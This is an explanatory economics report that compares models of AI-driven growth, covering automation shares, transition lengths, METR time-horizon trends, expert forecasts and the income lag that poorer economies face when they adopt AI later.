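The productivity gain from AI use comes almost entirely from a version of the static formula. In the substantial scenario, the gain is about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the fall in costs measured in logarithms. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the work and cuts costs by 26%, close to Acemoglu's estimates of 4.6% and 27%. The total gain is also about the same as Acemoglu's, but it arrives by 2030 rather than over ten years.

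GDP rises by more than productivity because automation frees workers for other tasks and gives firms a reason to invest. In the substantial scenario, four effects determine output per worker:

- Work done with AI gets cheaper, which adds 5.4%.
- Machines take over work from people, who can then do something else. After subtracting the new tasks created for people, this adds 6.8%.
- Spending shifts back towards the remaining human tasks, because they are weak links (σ is 0.5). This subtracts 2.0%.
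- Machines become scarcer and more expensive to rent, which subtracts 1.5%.

Together these raise output by about 9%. The full simulation gives 8.3%, partly because some displaced workers are unemployed.

The GDP gain depends on how easily the economy can add machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. If the supply increased by only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would fall from 32% to 21%. If capital were available without limit at today's price, the gain would be 43%.

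Growth reaches 15% in the extreme scenario because AI takes over a large share of human work quickly. In 2030, AI does 30% of all human work, equal to almost half of today's cognitive work. On the scenario's logistic curves, AI's share of human work rises from 17% to 30% during 2029 alone. Much of the total gain therefore comes in a single year, and the 15% growth rate would not last if the spread of AI slowed down.

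Faster research contributes very little. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. In this model, new ideas don't lead to more tasks being automated, which rules out the explosive growth that Aghion and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues (2026) found possible. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of faster research's contribution is probably a lower bound.

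Growth of this kind would hurt cognitive workers. In the extreme scenario, almost 18% of them are unemployed, and their wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Total pay hardly changes, so almost all of the gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would require transfers of about 9% of GDP.

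Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030. When they ran the model on each person's answers, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario.

The model's several shares are easy to confuse. Financial Express reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the extreme scenario's US GDP of $44 trillion at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He said that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks in that scenario. In the paper, AI can affect 80% of cognitive work by 2030 but does only 48% of it. The figure closest to "almost all" is 90%, the share of AI use that replaces the worker.

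### Growth rates at similar automation shares

The table compares the four models with Latham-Proença's log-linear mapping and Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past trends. The figure for the static formula is the estimated gain plus growth of 2% a year. The figures for Davidson's model and GATE are for the world, and the others are for the United States or the leading economies.

| Model | What the share counts | Share | Yearly growth |
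|---|---|---|---|
| Static formula, Acemoglu | Tasks worth doing with AI within ten years | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Static formula, Aghion and Bunel | Same | 30% | 2.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Human work done with AI, weighted by pay | 4% | 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Same | 12% | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Same | 30% | 15.4% |
| GATE, default | Labour tasks AI is able to do | 30% | over 20% |
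| GATE with three obstacles | Same | 40% | 12% |
| Davidson's model with a cap | Highest share of tasks AI can automate | 40% | 12% (peak) |
| Davidson's model with a cap | Same | 60% | 23% (peak) |
| Log-linear mapping (Latham-Proença) | Human tasks taken over since the start | 30% | 5.0% |
| Log-linear mapping (Latham-Proença) | Same | 60% | 9.3% |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends to 2075 | Human tasks taken over since 2023 | 59% | 2.5% |

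The shares aren't fully comparable. Korinek and colleagues include work that people do with AI's help, and excluding that work lowers their three figures to 2%, 9% and 27%. The shares in GATE and Davidson's model measure what AI is able to do, and both models assume that the economy uses it as soon as this is profitable and enough chips are available. The figures for mid-2026 suggest that people actually use AI for only a small part of the work it can affect.

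Different definitions don't explain most of the variation in growth estimates. Aghion and Bunel's estimate and the extreme scenario both have AI involved in 30% of the work, but AI adds 0.7 percentage points to growth in the first and 13 in the second. The extreme scenario assumes larger cost savings, which roughly double the total productivity gain from 6.8% to 13.4%. This gain arrives over six years instead of ten, so it averages 2.1 points a year, according to the MIT Stone Center. Most of it comes near the end, which raises the figure for the last year to 6.3 points. Investment and the release of workers for other tasks roughly double that figure.

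Growth in these models therefore depends heavily on how fast the automation share is rising, as well as how high it is. The log-linear mapping omits the speed, so at a newly automated share of 30% it gives 5.0% growth whether the economy took three years or thirty to reach that share.

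## How long the transition to full automation takes

Under the log-linear mapping, the transition length, T, determines only how soon the economy reaches each growth rate. Latham-Proença sets T at 15 years and tests values from 5 to 30.

### The choice of 15 years

Latham-Proença expects AI research and software-heavy industries to change within a few years, and allows roughly another decade for power supply, factories, logistics, regulation and the reorganisation of firms. These phases overlap, so adding their full lengths would overstate T. If the whole economy changed as fast as software, T would be about 5 years. Someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies could choose 30 years. The central value is a compromise between these views and is not estimated from data.

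The table applies the S-curve and the log-linear mapping to three transition lengths. Growth stays at 18% once the transition ends.

| Transition length (T) | Growth in year 5 | Growth in year 10 | Income after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% | 18% | 9.4 |
| 15 years | 4.4% | 12.2% | 3.7 |
| 30 years | 2.7% | 4.4% | 1.8 |
| No transition | 2% | 2% | 1.35 |

Few inputs matter as much. Even varying the full-automation growth rate from 10% to 30% changes income after 15 years less.

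The slowest large group of tasks largely determines T. Suppose office work makes up half of the tasks people do and goes from 5% to 95% automated in 5 years, while physical work makes up the other half and takes 20 years. If both start together, machines do half of these tasks by year 4 but don't reach 95% until about year 17.5. Automating the office work in one year would bring some growth forward, but it wouldn't change when machines reach 95%.

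### What 15 years implies about task difficulty

In the cost-threshold model, the length of the transition is the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings that separate easy tasks from hard ones. If costs halve every three years, five halvings take 15 years and cover the 32-fold spread calculated earlier. A thousandfold spread takes about 10 halvings, and a millionfold spread about 20.

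| Cost of a 95th-percentile task relative to a 5th-percentile task | T if costs halve every three years | T if costs halve every year |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 15 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | 30 years | 10 years |
| 1 million times | 60 years | 20 years |

Machine costs would have to halve every nine months to cover a millionfold spread in 15 years. The price of AI at a fixed test score has fallen faster than that, but battery prices halve only about every five years at the rate given earlier.

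Latham-Proença doesn't estimate the spread of task difficulty. Models that express difficulty as an amount of computation assume very wide spreads. In Bara's model, the physical task needs ten million times as much computation as the cognitive one, and in GATE the hardest task needs a billion times as much as the easiest. If the cost of computing keeps falling by a third a year, closing these assumed gaps would take about 40 years in Bara's model and 51 in GATE. Better algorithms would shorten both periods.

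Past automation gives a rough estimate of the true spread. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in US private business each year since 1950. At that pace, machines would need about 170 years to go from doing 5% of the tasks people do now to doing 95% of them. Since 1950, machines have also improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If that gap lasted for 170 years, machines would become about 460 times cheaper relative to people. If wages also rose by 2% a year relative to the rental price of machines, machines would become about 14,000 times cheaper.

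If the true spread lies between 460-fold and 14,000-fold and machine costs halve every three years, the transition would take between 27 and 41 years. To finish in 15 years, machine costs would have to halve every 13 to 20 months. This calculation is uncertain because it uses an automation rate that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT and assumes that the hardest tasks would continue the steady trend of the past 70 years. Still, it suggests that the transition would take more than 15 years unless machine costs fall much faster than in Latham-Proença's illustration, where costs halve every three years.

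### How fast AI time horizons are growing

The main evidence for a short transition comes from software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then finds the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, and calls this the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

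When choosing T, Latham-Proença relied on METR's estimates that time horizons double every four to seven months. The estimated doubling time was 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period after 2023. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) has since reported a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

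*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forum post, had already estimated the pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

To estimate T at this pace, suppose that every task in the economy resembled METR's, and that tasks ranged from 15 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours. AI would need 13 doublings to get from the shortest tasks to the longest, which would take just under four years at 3.6 months per doubling, or about seven and a half years at seven months per doubling. These figures are close to the fast end of Latham-Proença's range.

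Most of the economy doesn't resemble METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Helping a patient out of bed takes a nurse five minutes, yet a language model with a 27-hour time horizon can't do it. There's also no fixed way to convert a time horizon into an automation share, because a time horizon has no upper limit and the share can't exceed 100%. Finally, a time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, while the automation share counts only the work that firms have handed over to machines.

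Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. A model with a 50% success rate also needs someone to check all of its tasks, and checking a week's work can take a long time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common use of METR's trend as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

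Very long time horizons are also hard to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to create longer ones as models improved. Earlier in 2026, METR still considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Fast progress in software could shorten the rest of the transition if AI speeds up research. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks there is a more than 60% chance that AI research and development will need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Latham-Proença treats this as an informed personal forecast and doesn't use it to calculate T. In the 2026 work by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. That result is about how strong the feedback is once automation has happened, not when firms will automate the 5%.

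### How slowly firms adopt new technology

Electric motors took about forty years to spread through American factories. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, but they often had to wait until they built a new factory to do this. AI may similarly bring small gains to firms that add it to existing routines and larger ones to firms that reorganise.

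Electrification took longer than the slowest transition in Latham-Proença's range. If T were 40 years, growth in the leading economies would reach only about 3.4% after a decade.

Firms have begun using AI faster than that. Willison calculated that the share of large US firms using AI rose from around 30% to about 41% in eight months of 2026. If that rise follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 5% to 95% takes about eight years. But using AI is only a first step. Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites a survey in which most companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilot projects, and only about a third had begun to scale it up.

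Physical automation takes longer still because firms have to build the robots. Suppose today's robots could do 1% of all physical work. For robots to do all of it within ten years, their number would have to grow by almost 60% a year, doubling every 18 months. The supply of motors, batteries and electricity would have to keep up.

Past delays in adopting technology may be a poor guide to AI. Latham-Proença points out that firms adopted tractors, telephones and the internet for ordinary returns. If automation offered much higher returns, firms would have more reason to adopt it quickly. Higher returns would speed adoption less where shortages of electricity, skilled workers or machines hold it back.

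### What economists and AI experts forecast

Most economists expect AI to affect growth slowly, even if the technology itself advances fast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of US growth, first overall and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

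- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

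The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

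The other two scenarios hardly change growth. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter's account of the survey, reports essentially no acceleration in the slow scenario and annual growth 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher in the moderate one.

The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are much lower than the task models' growth rates for full automation. Machines in that scenario can do most work at human cost by 2030, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% almost two decades later. On Latham-Proença's log-linear curve, 3.5% growth corresponds to machines having taken over 16% of today's human tasks, and the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% corresponds to 32%. Economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050 in this scenario. The economists evidently don't assume that firms automate every task as soon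 as machines can do it cheaply.

Economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as their reason for forecasting modest growth, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. According to a shorter summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some also argued that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Latham-Proença replies that such forecasts allow for regulation and other frictions, whereas the 18% figure applies to an economy that has already automated everything.

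Economists were uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario, with a median 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2045–2049. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual probability distributions, they found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%.

They also found that experts disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about AI's abilities. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) also suggests that technologists and economists may differ mainly in their starting beliefs, not their beliefs about AI. If so, METR's newer figures might not change many growth forecasts, even though they came out nine months after the survey closed.

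The sample is small and may not represent the profession well. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The final group included just two of the well-known economists the researchers had approached. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and location, but this made little difference.

### Moll and Imas's case for 4–5%

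Moll and Imas's baseline is growth of 4–5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years, though they say they aren't making a forecast. They contrast this with the predictions of AI insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year.

They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. If income doubles in 15 years, it grows 4.7% a year, and if it rises tenfold in the same period, it grows 16.6% a year. Another 15 years at 16.6% would make people 100 times as rich as today. This is a useful check on casual predictions, but it isn't evidence against rapid growth, since today's incomes would probably have seemed just as implausible to people before the Industrial Revolution.

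Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires several things to happen together:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce.
- Someone has to buy the additional output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI must not destroy much economic value.
- AI has to automate research and make technology improve explosively.

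The five conditions aren't independent. For example, fast automation would raise the return on investment and give firms a reason to expand. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, there would be only a 17% chance that all five hold. The last condition isn't strictly necessary, since growth reaches 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios through capital accumulation alone, without automated research. The case against double-digit growth therefore rests mainly on the first three conditions.

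Latham-Proença's model can reproduce the 4–5% baseline in at least two ways. If all tasks are eventually automated, growth over the first 15 years averages 4–5% when T is between about 24 and 30 years. If T is 15 years and automation stops at 50%, income doubles in 15 years, which is growth of 4.7% a year. So a reader could accept Moll and Imas's baseline and still expect full automation within three decades.

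*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet from mid-August, about three weeks before Moll and Imas published their post. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who expect faster growth, put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

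At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. The participants' estimates may be further apart than this implies. Someone who expects to be much richer in a fast-growing economy may value the winnings less there, and so might accept these odds only if they thought the chance was well above 20%. The bet also uses a higher growth threshold than the claim in the post. If growth reached 12% a year by 2033, Moll would win the bet even though he and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

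### When the transition starts

Latham-Proença's central scenario doesn't determine who wins the bet, because it has no start date. In it, income first rises by 15% within a year about 11.6 years after the automation wave begins, so MacAskill's side would win only if the wave had begun by early 2022. If T were 5 years, the wave could begin as late as 2029 and MacAskill's side would still win.

Hanson's four-year shift from 25% to 75% of jobs has no calendar date either. Davidson's compute-based model and GATE give dates, but the dates depend on assumptions about how much computing power full automation needs.

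A forecast that machines will do all work by 2045 doesn't determine T, the length of the transition. It is consistent with both a 19-year transition that starts in 2026 and a 5-year one that starts in 2040. Income in 2045 would be much higher in the first case, because growth would have been above 2% for almost two decades.

Economists couldn't quickly tell from growth data that a transition had begun. With T at 15, growth is still 3.4% after almost four years. US GDP grew by more than 3.5% a year over the decade from 1992 to 2001, long before the current wave of AI.

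## The same curve delayed in poorer economies

The growth path described so far applies to the leading economies, and Latham-Proença counts China as one of them. Latham-Proença built the model to estimate what poorer economies lose by going through the same transition some years later. According to the Coefficient Giving blog post, income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a 25th today, and AI could open a similar gap much faster.

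### From a cost disadvantage to a lag

Under the cost rule, machines become cheaper than people later in a poorer economy because labour costs less per unit of work (c) and machines cost more to use (ω), for example when credit is expensive or engineers are scarce. Latham-Proença compares a leading economy, F, with a poorer one, P, and assumes that tasks are equally difficult in both and that machine costs fall at the same rate, λ.

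A firm automates a task when (c/ω) × e^(λt) reaches the task's difficulty. Setting this threshold equal in the two economies and solving for the difference in dates gives the adoption lag:

D = (1/λ) × ln[(ω_P/c_P) / (ω_F/c_F)] = h × log₂[(ω_P/c_P) / (ω_F/c_F)],

where h is the time machine costs take to halve. The expression in square brackets is the poorer economy's cost disadvantage. Task difficulty cancels out, so the delay is the same for every task and the whole S-curve shifts by D years. Overcoming a tenfold disadvantage takes log₂ 10, or 3.3, halvings. At three years each, that makes ten years.

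Comparing wages alone overstates how much later poorer economies will automate. Latham-Proença notes that an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also processes fewer accounts. If the Malawian accountant processes a tenth as many, the labour cost per account is a third of Seattle's, and automation comes 4.8 years later. If machines also cost 3.3 times as much to use in Malawi, that adds another 5.2 years.

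The lag is constant only if the cost disadvantage is constant. If labour costs in the leading economies rose fourfold relative to those in poorer ones, the lag would grow by six years, the time machine costs take to halve twice. Machine costs also fall at different rates for different work. At the rates of decline given earlier, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 11 months for AI but 16 years for lithium batteries. Automation of offices in poorer countries could therefore follow within a year, while automation of farms and building sites could lag by more than a decade. For this reason, Latham-Proença describes D as an effective average.

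### Why a fixed delay opens a growing gap

To isolate the effect of the delay, Latham-Proença compares two paths for the same poorer economy. On one it receives the boost to growth from AI immediately, and on the other it receives the same boost D years later. If b(t) is the boost in year t, the incomes y₀ (no delay) and y_D (delay) satisfy

ln(y₀/y_D) = ∫ b(s) ds, from s = t − D to s = t.

The right-hand side is the total boost from the last D years, which the delayed economy has yet to receive. As long as the boost is rising, each new year adds more to this total than the year that drops out of it, so the gap widens. It stops widening in year T + D, when both paths have the full boost, B. The ratio of incomes is then

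y₀/y_D = e^(BD).

In the central scenario, B is 16 percentage points and D is ten years, so the ratio is e^1.6, or 4.95. The table shows both paths for an economy that starts with an income of $4,200 per person and would grow by 2.5% a year without AI. Both figures are Latham-Proença's values for low- and middle-income countries outside China.

| Year | Growth, no delay | Growth, ten-year delay | Income, no delay | Income, ten-year delay | Ratio |
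|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | $4,200 | $4,200 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% | $5,000 | $4,800 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2.5% | $7,600 | $5,400 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 18.5% | 4.9% | $16,900 | $6,400 | 2.66 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 12.7% | $42,700 | $9,700 | 4.40 |
| 25 | 18.5% | 18.5% | $107,800 | $21,800 | 4.95 |

A lag of a given number of years creates a larger income gap when growth is faster. An economy ten years ahead of another is 1.22 times as rich if both grow at 2% a year, continuously compounded, and 6.05 times as rich if both grow at 18%. The second ratio is 4.95 times the first.

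The delayed economy still gains a great deal. Its income after 25 years is about 2.8 times what it would have been without AI.

After year 25 the two paths grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 4.95. If the boost later faded, the delayed economy would keep it a few years longer and eventually close the gap. In the task model, the boost fades and the gap closes whenever automation stops short of 100%. Latham-Proença also considers a future in which growth keeps accelerating and the gap widens rapidly, and one in which poorer countries catch up by copying ideas that cost nothing to share.

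### Why a fast transition implies a short lag

The transition length and the lag both depend on how fast machine costs fall. Dividing one formula by the other removes λ:

D/T = ln(cost disadvantage) / ln(spread of task difficulty),

where the spread is the cost of a 95th-percentile task relative to a 5th-percentile one. With a tenfold disadvantage and a 32-fold spread, the lag is always about two thirds of the transition length.

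| Machine costs halve every | Transition length (T) | Lag (D) | Final income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5.0 |
| 6 years | 30 years | 20 years | 25 |

Faster progress therefore shortens the lag in poorer economies. A five-year transition with a ten-year lag would require a cost disadvantage of about 1,000 times instead of ten times, and Latham-Proença calls this combination "internally strained". The combination could still occur for reasons outside the formula. Cheaper robots don't make a government build power lines sooner, so the part of the lag that comes from slow construction or weak institutions might not shrink.

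### How far behind poorer countries were in the past

Latham-Proença can't measure the cost disadvantage directly and bases the ten-year delay mainly on history. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. They fitted a curve of the same shape to each technology in each country. The curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country used it less intensively.

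On average, countries adopted a technology 42 years after its invention, but the gap between fast adopters (the 10th percentile) and slow ones (the 90th percentile) has shrunk. It was 55 years for electricity, eight for mobile phones, and six for personal computers and the internet. Latham-Proença uses these six to eight years as the delay in arrival and adds a few more years to account for less intensive use.

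Slow and fast adopters aren't the same as poor and rich countries. Comin and Mestieri also fitted separate trends for Western and non-Western countries, which imply that a technology invented in 1983 would arrive only about three years later in non-Western countries. Judging by arrival times alone, a ten-year delay looks long.

However, non-Western countries use a technology about half as intensively as Western ones (47%), and the gap is wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Comin and Mestieri find that without this widening, the ratio of Western to non-Western incomes would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. Instead, it rose from 1.9 to 7.2.

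One of their simulations nevertheless supports the formula for the income gap. They kept adoption lags and intensity of use at their 1820 levels, with non-Western countries 42.5 years behind, and raised growth at the technological frontier from 0.2% to 2% a year. The income gap grew by a factor of 2.1, close to the formula's e^(0.018 × 42.5), or 2.15. But the formula assumes a fixed delay, while actual delays shrank, and less intensive use of technology caused most of the widening in the 20th century.

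A lasting shortfall in intensity corresponds to a lower automation ceiling rather than a lag, so no value of D can reproduce it. Latham-Proença acknowledges this and calls the extra years a conservative approximation.

### How far behind they are in using AI

Poorer countries already use AI less. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that use in sub-Saharan Africa is below 10%, between a third and a half of the rate in Europe or the Western Hemisphere. The figures come from Microsoft, which uses activity on its own software to estimate the share of people who have used a generative AI product. In early 2026 the share was 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya and below 8% in Ethiopia, according to TechCentral.

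The gap has widened recently. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* reports that AI adoption rose from 24.7% to 27.5% in the Global North and from 14.1% to 15.4% in the Global South. The gap in percentage points would also widen at first if both regions followed the same S-curve a fixed number of years apart, so the lag isn't necessarily getting longer.

AI use is a poor guide to automation. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) comes closer to measuring productive use by studying which occupations benefit from AI, based on records from Anthropic. Its concentration index is near 1.0 in developing economies, where a small group of professionals accounts for virtually all of the value, and averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income economies. AI use spreads more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

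The lag also depends on the kind of work people do. Schindler and colleagues estimate that about 80% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure to current AI, compared with about 45% in Europe. Latham-Proença lists this difference among the reasons for a lag but leaves it out of the formula by assuming the same mix of tasks everywhere.

Africa has also adopted some technologies quickly. It skipped landlines in favour of mobile phones, and by the end of 2024 it had about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered mobile money accounts. Mobile money needed little besides a phone and a network, but automated factories need reliable electricity, and 78% of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report routine power cuts.

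### What the delay would cost

Latham-Proença adds up the income gap over 25 years for 5.4 billion people. Discounted at 4% a year, the lost income comes to about $1.25 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's current yearly output.

A second estimate measures welfare, assuming that a given percentage increase in income is worth the same to everyone. In the funder's accounting unit, CG$, raising one person's income by 1% for a year is worth CG$500. The ten-year delay is then a loss of CG$6.14 quadrillion, or about 1.9 billion lives by the funder's standard conversion. Shortening the delay from ten years to nine would be worth CG$381 trillion, or about 115 million lives.

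The table shows how the total changes when one input varies.

| Input | Low value | Central value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag (D) | 5 years: 3.71 | 10 years: 6.14 | 20 years: 7.57 |
| Automation ceiling (f_max) | 50%: 2.28 | 75%: 3.96 | 100%: 6.14 |
| Full-automation growth rate (g_full) | 10%: 3.17 | 18%: 6.14 | 30%: 10.42 |
| Transition length (T) | 5 years: 9.00 | 15 years: 6.14 | 30 years: 2.43 |

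*Welfare cost of the delay over 25 years, in quadrillions of CG$. The central scenario uses a ceiling of 100%.*

Doubling the lag from 10 to 20 years raises the cost by less than a quarter, mainly because the calculation stops at year 25. With a 20-year lag, the income ratio would keep rising until year 35, when it would reach 25.

The row for transition length is misleading because it keeps the lag at ten years throughout. If machine costs fell fast enough to complete the transition in five years, a tenfold disadvantage would cause a lag of only 3.3 years. With that lag, the delay would cost about CG$3.5 quadrillion instead of 9.00, so a faster transition would lower this cost rather than raise it.

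All of these totals assume a strong takeoff. In an IMF study, Schindler and colleagues use the static task formula to estimate that AI will raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% over a decade under current conditions. With faster adoption and large gains in farming, productivity would rise by 2.1% and GDP by about 4%. In Latham-Proença's scenario, an economy without a delay is 40% richer after ten years than it would have been without AI. The IMF study doesn't assume full automation, so it doesn't refute this scenario, but it doesn't support gains this large either.

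### Curves that were never completed

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, read a draft of the blog post and objected that poorer countries often didn't follow earlier technological curves to the end. For example, Schindler and colleagues report that about half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa still lack reliable electricity.

*Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) examines 1,097 five-year changes in countries' positions relative to the United States. It sorts countries into four groups separately by capital intensity, education and skills, and productivity. At historical rates, a country takes an average of 16 years to leave the lowest group in capital intensity, 32 in education and skills, and 44 in productivity. Countries evidently acquire machines and schooling sooner than they learn to use them productively.

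These figures are consistent with a fixed lag, because when growth is steady, a country that always trails by the same number of years stays at the same relative level. But they suggest that importing machines won't be enough.

Latham-Proença concedes that assuming a complete curve is "probably too optimistic", and argues that giving poorer countries a lower ceiling would strengthen the case for helping them catch up. The argument is only partly right. If their automation stopped at 50%, their growth boost would be 5.7 percentage points instead of 16, and they would fall further behind the leading economies for as long as those growth rates lasted. But the welfare cost of a ten-year delay would fall from CG$6.14 quadrillion to CG$2.28 quadrillion, because the delayed boost would be smaller. Raising the ceiling, for example by building power grids and training managers, could then matter more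 than shortening the delay.

### Skills, trade and capital

AI might shorten the lag by replacing scarce expertise. The Coefficient Giving post gives the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers and asks an AI model instead. In the lag formula, halving the cost disadvantage shortens the lag by one halving time, which would cut it from ten years to seven.

There are early signs of such gains. Schindler and colleagues cite a study in which farmers who received AI advice by text message harvested 16.6% more than a comparison group, and another in Kenya in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors by 16% across nearly 40,000 patient visits. Latham-Proença considers this a reason for hope but not enough to overcome expensive machines, low wages and missing infrastructure. That argument is reasonable for factories and construction but weaker for medicine,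 teaching and farm advice, where the main shortage is often knowledge that a phone can deliver.

Imam and Temple use two scenarios, meant as illustrations rather than forecasts, to show how much AI's effect depends on which countries benefit. If AI made it easier for countries throughout the productivity distribution to move up, the average time to leave the lowest productivity group would fall from 44 years to 29. If it mainly helped countries with stronger skills, the average would rise to 59 years.

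Trade could also help, since fast-growing economies buy more from abroad. Latham-Proença expects the benefit to be limited mostly to tourism, minerals and energy, because automated factories in rich countries and China would outcompete low-wage ones. Andersen similarly argues that the countries that did catch up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and that automation may prevent others from doing the same. Both arguments depend on robots doing most physical work. Latham-Proença accepts that if they don't, poorer countries could specialise in that work and the conclusions would change considerably. Even with full automation, countries that own scarce minerals could do much better than the model implies.

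The model also leaves out capital flows between countries. Latham-Proença expects investors to move money to the leading economies, where AI raises returns, which would push up interest rates elsewhere. Higher rates alone would lengthen the lag only modestly. If machine prices halve every three years, the yearly rental price of a machine is about 28% of its purchase price at an interest rate of 5%, and 38% at 15%. This difference adds 1.3 years to the lag.

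The amount of capital needed is a bigger problem. Countries with an average income of $4,200 would find it very hard to finance the 56% investment share in Korinek and Suh's calibration from their own savings. Schindler and colleagues doubt that private investors will fill the gap unaided. In the African infrastructure sectors that attracted the most private money, roughly half of projects relied on public support. Foreign investors could still finance much of the investment if returns were high enough, but they would then own the machines and collect the profits. GDP might follow the delayed curve while local incomes fell well short of it.
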